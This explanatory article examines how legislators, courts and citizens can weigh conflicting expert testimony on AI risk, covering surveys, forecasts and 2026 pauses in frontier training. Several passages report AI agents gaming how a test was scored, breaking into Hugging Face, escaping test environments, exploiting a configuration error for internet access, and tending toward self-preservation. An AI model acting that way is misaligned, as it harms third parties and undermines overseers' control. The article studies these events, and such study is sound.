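# Expert testimony and public participation in decisions about AI risk

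## What is being decided, and who testifies about it

Expert testimony is a statement by a specialist to people who must make a decision but cannot fully check the matter themselves. Courts have long relied on it, and so do legislatures, regulators and panels of ordinary citizens. AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause large-scale harm, up to and including human extinction. Much of the expert testimony about it is rejected by other qualified experts. Most of the decisions this testimony bears on are made by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time. Non-specialists (jurors, legislators and citizens without training in the field) take part in those decisions, if at all, through a few procedures that differ considerably in how they select experts and test their claims.

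### A training run on hold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to go ahead with its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. The month before, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might be able to mount serious cyberattacks without human help. On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the run would stay on hold while staff trained on a smaller scale, checked the safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that a system behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, according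 to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Nobody could know beforehand what the run would produce. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes large training runs in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people conducting them.

The decision involves three kinds of questions. The factual questions are how likely the run is to produce a system that does serious harm, and whether the safeguards will hold if it does. The evaluative questions are what likelihood of harm is acceptable, for what benefit, and to whom. The practical question is whether to go ahead, wait, go ahead under conditions, or write a rule that also settles the next case.

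### What expertise adds

Specialists have a clear advantage on the factual questions. To find out whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in July, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting where it could try to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. A juror can follow this result but could not have produced it, and would probably not notice a flaw in the set-up. But the figures describe test conditions, and Pachocki concedes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, so concluding from the tests that Astra is safe in use remains a judgement. Skill at building AI also does not guarantee knowledge of how it might go wrong. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential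 Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of the AI experts who answered were unfamiliar with core concepts of AI safety.

How much risk to accept is a separate question, which other industries have answered with numerical limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. These limits express a society's risk tolerance, which is how much probability of a given harm it will accept for a given benefit. Engineers can work out whether a reactor meets the limits, but they have no better claim to set them than the people who live near the plant.

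This difference came up at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026. Speaker Julie Menin asked company representatives to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe, as Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable. She answered the evaluative question of what risk is acceptable without answering the factual question of how large the risk is. But the number matters more than she suggested, because if even 1% is too much, a developer needs some reason to think the risk is lower than that before it proceeds.

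Menin also raised a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". The remark is compatible with Dwyer's answer if the bad things Altman meant are less severe than the catastrophes she meant. But both are claims about what other people should accept, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed.

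People who agree on the facts and on how much risk to tolerate could still disagree about what to do. Proposals in the US Congress in December 2026 included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most capable models, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. Choosing among these requires knowing what inspectors can check, what courts will uphold and how rivals would respond. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, identifies the fear that China wins if America slows down as the main argument against binding rules. That is largely a claim about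 Chinese policy, which a machine-learning researcher may understand no better than the audience does.

### Where facts and values mix

Risk management standards try to separate questions of fact from questions of value by addressing them in sequence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process in which risk analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of a harm, and risk evaluation then compares the estimate with criteria the organisation set beforehand. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which the public defines the values and priorities and experts handle the technical implementation.

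The developers' own documents show how hard that line is to maintain. Under OpenAI's rules, a model's cyber capability is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention. Testers can examine whether Astra can do this, but setting the threshold at many systems rather than one reflects somebody's view of how much danger justifies extra precautions. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier developers mostly use such capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk, without expressing the risk directly as a likelihood and severity of harm. A developer can therefore apply its threshold correctly without stating what probability of disaster it accepts.

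Where to place the burden of proof also depends on values. On 7 August OpenAI had not established that Astra had critical capabilities, but it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule them out, and it added monitoring for that reason. A company that waited for proof would lose less time to false alarms but miss more real dangers. Experiments can help estimate how often each error occurs, but which error is worse depends on what people care about.

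Risk assessments also depend on the baseline. Some developers measure the extra risk of a new model against their own previous model or a competitor's, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed while each comparison looks harmless. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. An expert who testifies that a system is "acceptably safe" is reporting both a finding and a preference. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definition of "systemic" risk from Californian and European Union law.

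The distinction is still useful, mainly for questioning witnesses. A legislator can ask for the estimate separately from the verdict, then ask how the verdict would change under a stricter threshold. The distinction works less well as a sequence in which experts settle the facts and the public then supplies the values, because someone has to choose the thresholds, baselines and definitions first. That choice may reflect an ethical viewpoint that, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, people rarely make explicit. Public consultation can't be assumed either. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reviewers gave one developer 0% for consultation because they found no evidence that it had asked the public what levels of risk they find acceptable.

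### The harms in question, and the events of 2026

The evidence for the harms grouped under AI risk varies widely. Cyberattacks by AI agents that exceed their instructions have already happened. Pachocki's essay describes possible future harms: engineered pathogens, an extreme concentration of power in the few people who control very large computers, and agents that bargain with, trick or blackmail people to pursue their own objectives. The most extreme harm is a general loss of control over AI. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the developer Anthropic, told the New York council that he thought this was more likely than not on the current path, and that it could end in human extinction. A witness's estimate that "the risk" is 10% is hard to interpret unless the witness specifies which harm it refers to, and by when.

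Events in 2026 made the question practical. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026); it has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The heads of the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, and Democrats, who retake Congress in 2027, want to go further and legislate.

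### Who testifies

Organisers often invite several kinds of witness to the same event. For a private Senate briefing on 16 September 2026, Sanders lined up witnesses whose knowledge came from different sources: the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

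Academic researchers know the published literature, the theory, and the results of experiments on models available outside AI companies, but they generally cannot see unreleased models or the safeguards around them. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who compares the developers' course to Russian roulette, is one such researcher. Many others who count as experts are also academics. Among the 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about 45% of those with a listed employer worked at a university and 4% at a frontier AI company.

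Company employees can have that inside view. Only an insider could have disclosed, as Pachocki did, that OpenAI's evaluations show its monitoring of models' written reasoning becoming less dependable. But employees also answer to an employer with products to sell, and they may know their own department much better than the rest of the firm. When Dwyer was asked in New York about researchers whom OpenAI had fired, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents, she said she had played no part in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason.

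Former employees can describe how colleagues talked and how the company made decisions, up to the day they left. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Executives and senior researchers tone down their phrasing for the press, he wrote, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (The Washington Times, 2026). This is first-hand evidence of what some insiders say they fear. His view that humanity will probably lose control is a forecast rather than an observation, though his years in the laboratories make him better informed about it.

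Independent evaluators can examine a company from the inside only on terms the company grants. For the inquiry by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, into the Hugging Face attack, two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days and concentrated on one week of events. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Such evaluators can compare a company's account with what its systems did, but only where they have access. When METR and Redwood later reported further weaknesses, OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, and METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. Landemore and Tang add that evaluators engaged by developers judge against thresholds the developers define,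 which leaves the evaluative question unresolved.

Forecasters have first-hand knowledge of their method and past record, but not of the event they predict. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a Senate subcommittee a personal guess of about 50% that companies will have automated the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. He also told the senators that he had resigned from OpenAI, where he worked on forecasting, partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. A listener might reasonably trust his account of why he left but doubt the 50%, or the other way round.

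The people affected by the harm can also testify. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, can describe what the attack did to his company. In the statement Common Dreams quoted, he also argued for open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. That is a view about policy, and it suits a business built on sharing models. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, responded less graciously to OpenAI's disclosure, saying he would celebrate when the company stopped putting his life at risk. If the harm is extinction, everyone alive can say the same, and no particular group of victims can speak for the rest.

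### The procedures

Which of these people get a hearing, and who questions them, depends on the procedure.

- A trial settles one dispute between parties. Each side calls its own experts, the judge rules on admissibility, that is, whether a piece of evidence may reach the jury, and the opposing side cross-examines.
- In a legislative hearing elected members choose the witnesses and question them, sometimes under oath, and any decision comes later. In New York three former researchers and representatives of four companies testified, while SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).
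- A science court is a proposed public procedure in which scientists argue opposing factual claims before neutral judges, who rule on the facts and leave policy to others. It leans heavily on the line between facts and values.
- A citizen forum is any body of ordinary people who hear evidence, discuss it and report, such as a citizens' assembly, a citizens' jury or a deliberative poll (a survey of a random sample before and after its members read balanced material, discuss it and question experts). Organisers commonly pick the members by sortition, a lottery that they usually adjust so that the group resembles the population.
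- In a company decision, executives and staff weigh the evidence against thresholds that the company itself adopted, and outsiders take part mostly by invitation. OpenAI restarted its training run in this way.

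## What the experts disagree about

Researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists all three estimates and notes that they rest on different assumptions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a wider range, from 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy).

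People who volunteer such figures are a poor guide to what the whole field thinks. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory staff, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Surveys reach more people, but each also has a selection problem.

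### Who answered the surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 specialists, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons people gave, and participants can revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the influence of well-known experts, and repeating the questions clears up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

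This study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited 826 people from their own database and on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, and there is no response rate for them. All these routes favour people who already think about AI risk, and the organisers accept that their volunteers may worry more than experts in general. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Two of the bank's staff joined the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, but that is too few to shift the averages much.

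Participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 risks they knew about. Three risks tied for the highest average severity: dangerous capabilities (models able to deceive, hack or develop weapons), competitive dynamics (developers or states racing one another), and weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power came just behind, as did false information. The top five are within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale, so their order means little.

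After three rounds, participants still disagreed about which risks matter most. When they named their three main worries, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. They largely agreed that the public is highly vulnerable and that governments and developers of general-purpose AI bear most of the responsibility. They differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

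AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys more broadly, inviting everyone who published at six leading AI venues, whether or not they study risk. Its latest results came out in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Respondents gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 round. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

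Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and it is hard to know which way that biases the result. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this in the 2023 round and found that most groups responded at similar rates (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). This check works only for traits that researchers can look up, so it can't cover the opinions of people who never answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts also thinks its sample includes too few staff from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

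The same respondents were split over what speed of global AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster than today, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. More of them had serious concerns about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, instead surveys a standing panel repeatedly. It compares experts with the public and with superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record of accurate prediction. The panel answered questions for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One topic was an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute recruits people it considers top scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, so the panel reflects its own idea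 of an expert. Its summary of this round gives medians but no response rate.

Averages from the panel also conceal how unsure its members are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's founding paper, attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty, which a witness leaves out by giving only a single number.

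### Taking an estimate apart

A single probability of disaster combines several judgements, and two experts may disagree about only some of them. *The Economics of p(doom)* therefore splits the probability into four components. The following example needs only three of them to show why this helps. It uses invented numbers for two experts estimating the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

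| Step | Alarmed expert | Sceptical expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI system capable of causing extinction | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Safeguards fail, if such a system exists | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| The failure ends in extinction, if safeguards fail | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |
| All three happen (product) | 10% | 0.2% | 50 |

The alarmed expert's estimate of 10% is fifty times the sceptic's 0.2%. A legislator who hears only those two figures may think the experts disagree about everything. They differ by a factor of two on how fast AI will improve, and by a factor of five on both the safeguards and the chance of containing a failure. A long argument about how fast AI will improve would therefore settle little. If the sceptic conceded that step completely, her estimate would rise from 0.2% to 0.4%. If she conceded the step about safeguards instead, it would rise to 1%. It would be more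 useful to ask her why she trusts the safeguards and why she thinks people could contain a failure.

This method works only if experts assume, when giving the number for each step, that the earlier steps have already happened. A system capable of causing extinction may also be unusually good at getting round safeguards, so an expert who pictures today's chatbots at the second step will give too low a figure. The table also covers only one route to extinction, so a full estimate would have to add any others.

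### How capable AI will become

Much of the alarm is about AI that does AI research. If each model helps to build a better one, progress could accelerate until nobody has time to test a system before its successor arrives. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier laboratories. The laboratory researchers may know something the academics don't, since they see unreleased models, but they may also have absorbed the expectations of the people around them.

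Sceptics reply that some parts of research would stay slow even with cleverer software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two examples: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. The report also cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon compress six years of advances, such as those from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so a large part of their doubt was about whether AI would reach that level.

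Experts disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. When the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22% said that it does, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About half of the researchers thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much stricter definition, and its median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. That date may well be too late, since the institute concluded from recent benchmark results, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that its median expert was substantially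 underestimating progress.

Experts on the institute's 2026 panel thought a catastrophe was more likely if AI progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2%. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median was 10%. Individual experts are much further apart than these two medians.

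### Whether safeguards will hold

Experts who expected AI to have the same capabilities would still disagree about whether people could keep control of it. The more alarmed experts argue that when a person gives an AI agent a goal, the agent finds its own way to reach it, which may include steps nobody wanted. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents. Many safety researchers expect this problem to be worse in more capable systems because of "instrumental convergence". Systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, since an agent can't achieve anything once it is switched off. People are also handing more decisions to AI, which makes mistakes harder to reverse. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction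 warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Someone can expect safeguards to fail sometimes and serious accidents to happen, and still think extinction very unlikely. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments into protective rules. This fits with the panel's other answers, in which the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert a 62% chance, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

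The weak point of this argument is that warnings have to come while people can still act on them. Events in 2026 support both sides. Developers paused training after their agents escaped, which is the sort of response sceptics predict. But they resumed within weeks, and the accord they signed with the government was voluntary.

Participants in the Delphi study put the chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at about 12% if they took "pragmatic" measures. The organisers described those measures only as cost-effective efforts to address the risks, so one participant may have had a testing requirement in mind and another an international treaty. Such differences in interpretation may explain some of the disagreement about whether safeguards work.

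### What counts as a catastrophe

The surveys also measured different harms over different periods, and headlines tend to report all of them as the risk from AI.

| Who answered | Harm | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Dangerous capabilities lead, for example, to over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
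| AI Impacts respondents, as reported by Portfolio | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | An AI-caused catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |

A cyberattack that destroyed $110 billion and killed nobody would count only in the first two rows. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left everyone alive, only the third row would clearly include it. So one witness could accurately quote 21.5% for 2030 and another could accurately quote 0.08% for the same year without the two disagreeing about anything.

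Small changes in a question's wording also affect experts' forecasts. AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. The two questions sound nearly the same, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

Reporting can introduce further errors. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first mistakenly presented this forecast of the panel's answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a reader objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

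### Familiarity with the safety literature

Some experts may disagree because they have read different things. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience, most of whom had published papers at a major conference, and 111 (10%) replied. He found two clusters of belief. One is that AI is a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves. The other is that advanced AI is more like an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

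Field asked respondents how strongly they agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.3, industry staff 2.7 and academics 2.9. Familiarity with the literature followed a similar pattern. Overall, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas.

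Field's data can't show that sceptics would change their minds if they read more about AI's dangers. People who already worry about AI are more likely to do that reading, and people who find the basic argument weak have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. They also knew somewhat less than the other respondents about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that the alarmed camp needs to spend more time with real systems. The camps also overlap more than their labels suggest, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

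### An attempt to close the gap

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It tested whether informed people's views would converge if they argued for long enough. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports how likely each side thought it was that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants, who were all specialists in the field, put the chance at 20%. The 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

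The participants searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates, or 1 percentage point out of 20. Neither side moved substantially towards the other during the project.

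The participants had spent weeks discussing each other's arguments, so ignorance of the other side's case is a poor explanation for their disagreement. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that wiping out humanity quickly would be very hard. Theoretical arguments did not persuade them, though they said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour might. The concerned group thought the past would be a poor guide once something more intelligent than people, with its own goals, arrived.

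The two sides were much closer about the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years and also counted huge falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this as one of the project's most striking results. Much of the original gap was therefore about when the harm would come and how complete it would be. The project had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so the results are weak evidence of how common either view is. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, later presented the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

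Since then the Forecasting Research Institute has relied more on conditional questions about what would follow if AI reached a given level. In its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how particular AI capabilities and safeguards would change it. The experts thought the risk would rise substantially if models passed certain tests. Such answers are easier to use in a hearing than one overall number, because others can check whether a model has passed the tests.

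The attack on Hugging Face was close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, but it doesn't settle the argument. The agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored and game it. A sceptic can call this cheating on an exam, which shows no sign of a wish for power. An alarmed expert can answer that the agents broke into another company to achieve a trivial goal, which is what instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. Evidence of how such agents respond to attempts to shut them down would bear more directly on the dispute.

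## How a non-specialist can judge between experts

One expert describes the attack on Hugging Face as cheating in an exam, and another as an early case of instrumental convergence. A legislator who hears both can't settle the matter by examining the agents herself. She invited the experts because she doesn't trust her own opinion of AI, so she can't use that opinion to judge them either. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks how someone in her position could be justified in trusting one of two rival experts more than the other without becoming an expert. *Embracing Deference*, by Cheng, Currier and Hampton, credits the most famous version of the puzzle in American law to Judge Learned Hand, who asked how a jury can judge between two statements that each rest on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own".

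A juror has a similar difficulty when two eyewitnesses contradict each other. She did not see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for comparable checks on experts and proposes five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments and their replies to each other, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

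### Arguments and replies

Goldman divides experts' statements into esoteric ones, which only a specialist can check, and exoteric ones, which anyone can. An example of an esoteric statement is "This training method will still work on larger models", while "Nobody outside the company has tested this model" is exoteric. Most steps in a technical argument are esoteric, and a non-specialist usually can't tell how strongly they support the conclusion either, so she can rarely accept a conclusion based on the argument alone.

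A non-specialist can watch how two experts respond to each other. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while he never answers hers. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a sign, though not proof, that she knows more about the question. Quick and smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. Asking both experts to reply in writing would remove some of the advantage that debating skill and coaching provide.

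On AI risk, watching for an expert to run out of answers is a better way to spot weak witnesses than to choose between strong ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, concerned and sceptical participants spent weeks on each other's arguments, and neither side changed its views much. This check probably would not have helped a listener choose between them.

### Agreement between experts

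When two experts disagree, the obvious next step is to ask what the others think. Goldman warns that a large group of experts may be worth no more than one, if the rest simply adopted that one's opinion. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters. Written in terms of odds, it is:

new odds = old odds × (chance that the expert asserts the claim if it is true ÷ chance that she asserts it if it is false)

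Suppose a legislator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a claim is true, or 20%, and that any expert who looks into the claim is three times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. If one such expert asserts it, the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. How much four more experts who agree should raise the odds depends on how they reached their view.

| How the other four experts reached their view | Total multiplier | New odds | Probability |
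|---|---|---|---|
| Each investigated independently | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 | 243 to 4 | 98% |
| Each checked the first expert's paper lightly, and is 1.2 times likelier to agree if the claim is true | 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 6.2 | 6.2 to 4 | 61% |
| Each repeats the first expert's paper | 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

In the bottom row, the four experts would have repeated the paper whether or not it was right, so each multiplies the odds by 1. Goldman points out that someone who follows a colleague only 40% of the time also adds nothing if she is as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right. Her agreement counts only if she had some chance of catching his mistake, for example by running her own experiment or testing his reasons against objections he had not considered.

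A well-informed minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose three independent experts assert the claim and ten others, all relying on the same paper, reject it. If rejections are as reliable as assertions, the three assertions multiply the odds by 27 and the ten rejections together divide them by 3. The odds become 9 to 4, or 69% in favour. A legislator who counted all thirteen experts as independent would divide the odds by 2,187 and conclude that the claim was almost certainly false.

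In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's principle about experts who are not independent does not always hold. A follower may have a talent for choosing whom to follow, and the listener can then learn something from her agreement even if she never looked at the evidence. A follower who picks reliable leaders is somewhat more likely to agree with a claim when it is true than when it is false, so her multiplier in the odds formula is above 1, though probably well below 3.

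It is hard to find experts on AI risk who formed their views independently. Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their shared alarm may come partly from reading the same things. Sceptics may also have read the same things, or may share an assumption that the world changes slowly. When participants in a Delphi study converge, they may have tested one another's reasons and found them good, or they may have gone along with the group, and the final figures don't show which happened. A legislator can learn more by asking each witness what first convinced them and which parts of the argument they have checked for themselves.

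She should also be wary of the multiplier. Doctors have diagnosed enough patients for others to estimate how often they are right, but nobody has a similar record on extinction from AI. The 3 in this example is therefore an assumption, and for some witnesses the right figure may be close to 1.

### Credentials and other appraisals

A non-specialist can also ask what other experts think of a witness. Goldman counts degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as such appraisals, because established members of a field award them to people who have mastered its methods and accepted facts. These credentials are therefore only as reliable as the field that awards them. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, which had plenty of credentials but, Dawes argued, doubtful expertise behind them.

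It is unclear which credentials are relevant to AI risk. A machine learning prize shows that other researchers admire the winner's work on building AI systems, but the winner may not know the safety literature or understand Chinese policy.

Even defining an expert is difficult here. Goldman's definition requires an expert to hold a substantial body of true beliefs about the subject, and nobody can yet verify which beliefs about extinction are true. John Hardwig, in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), asks instead whether someone has carried out a sustained, systematic inquiry. An outsider can check this more easily, by looking at what a witness has studied and for how long, but people on both sides of the dispute about AI meet the standard.

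### Interests and biases

It is often easier to find out about an expert's interests than about their competence. Goldman argues that a listener with no other evidence should trust an unbiased expert over a clearly biased one. He cites research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason to want to know who paid for a study, though it doesn't prove that the companies' studies were wrong, because companies may choose to study their most promising drugs.

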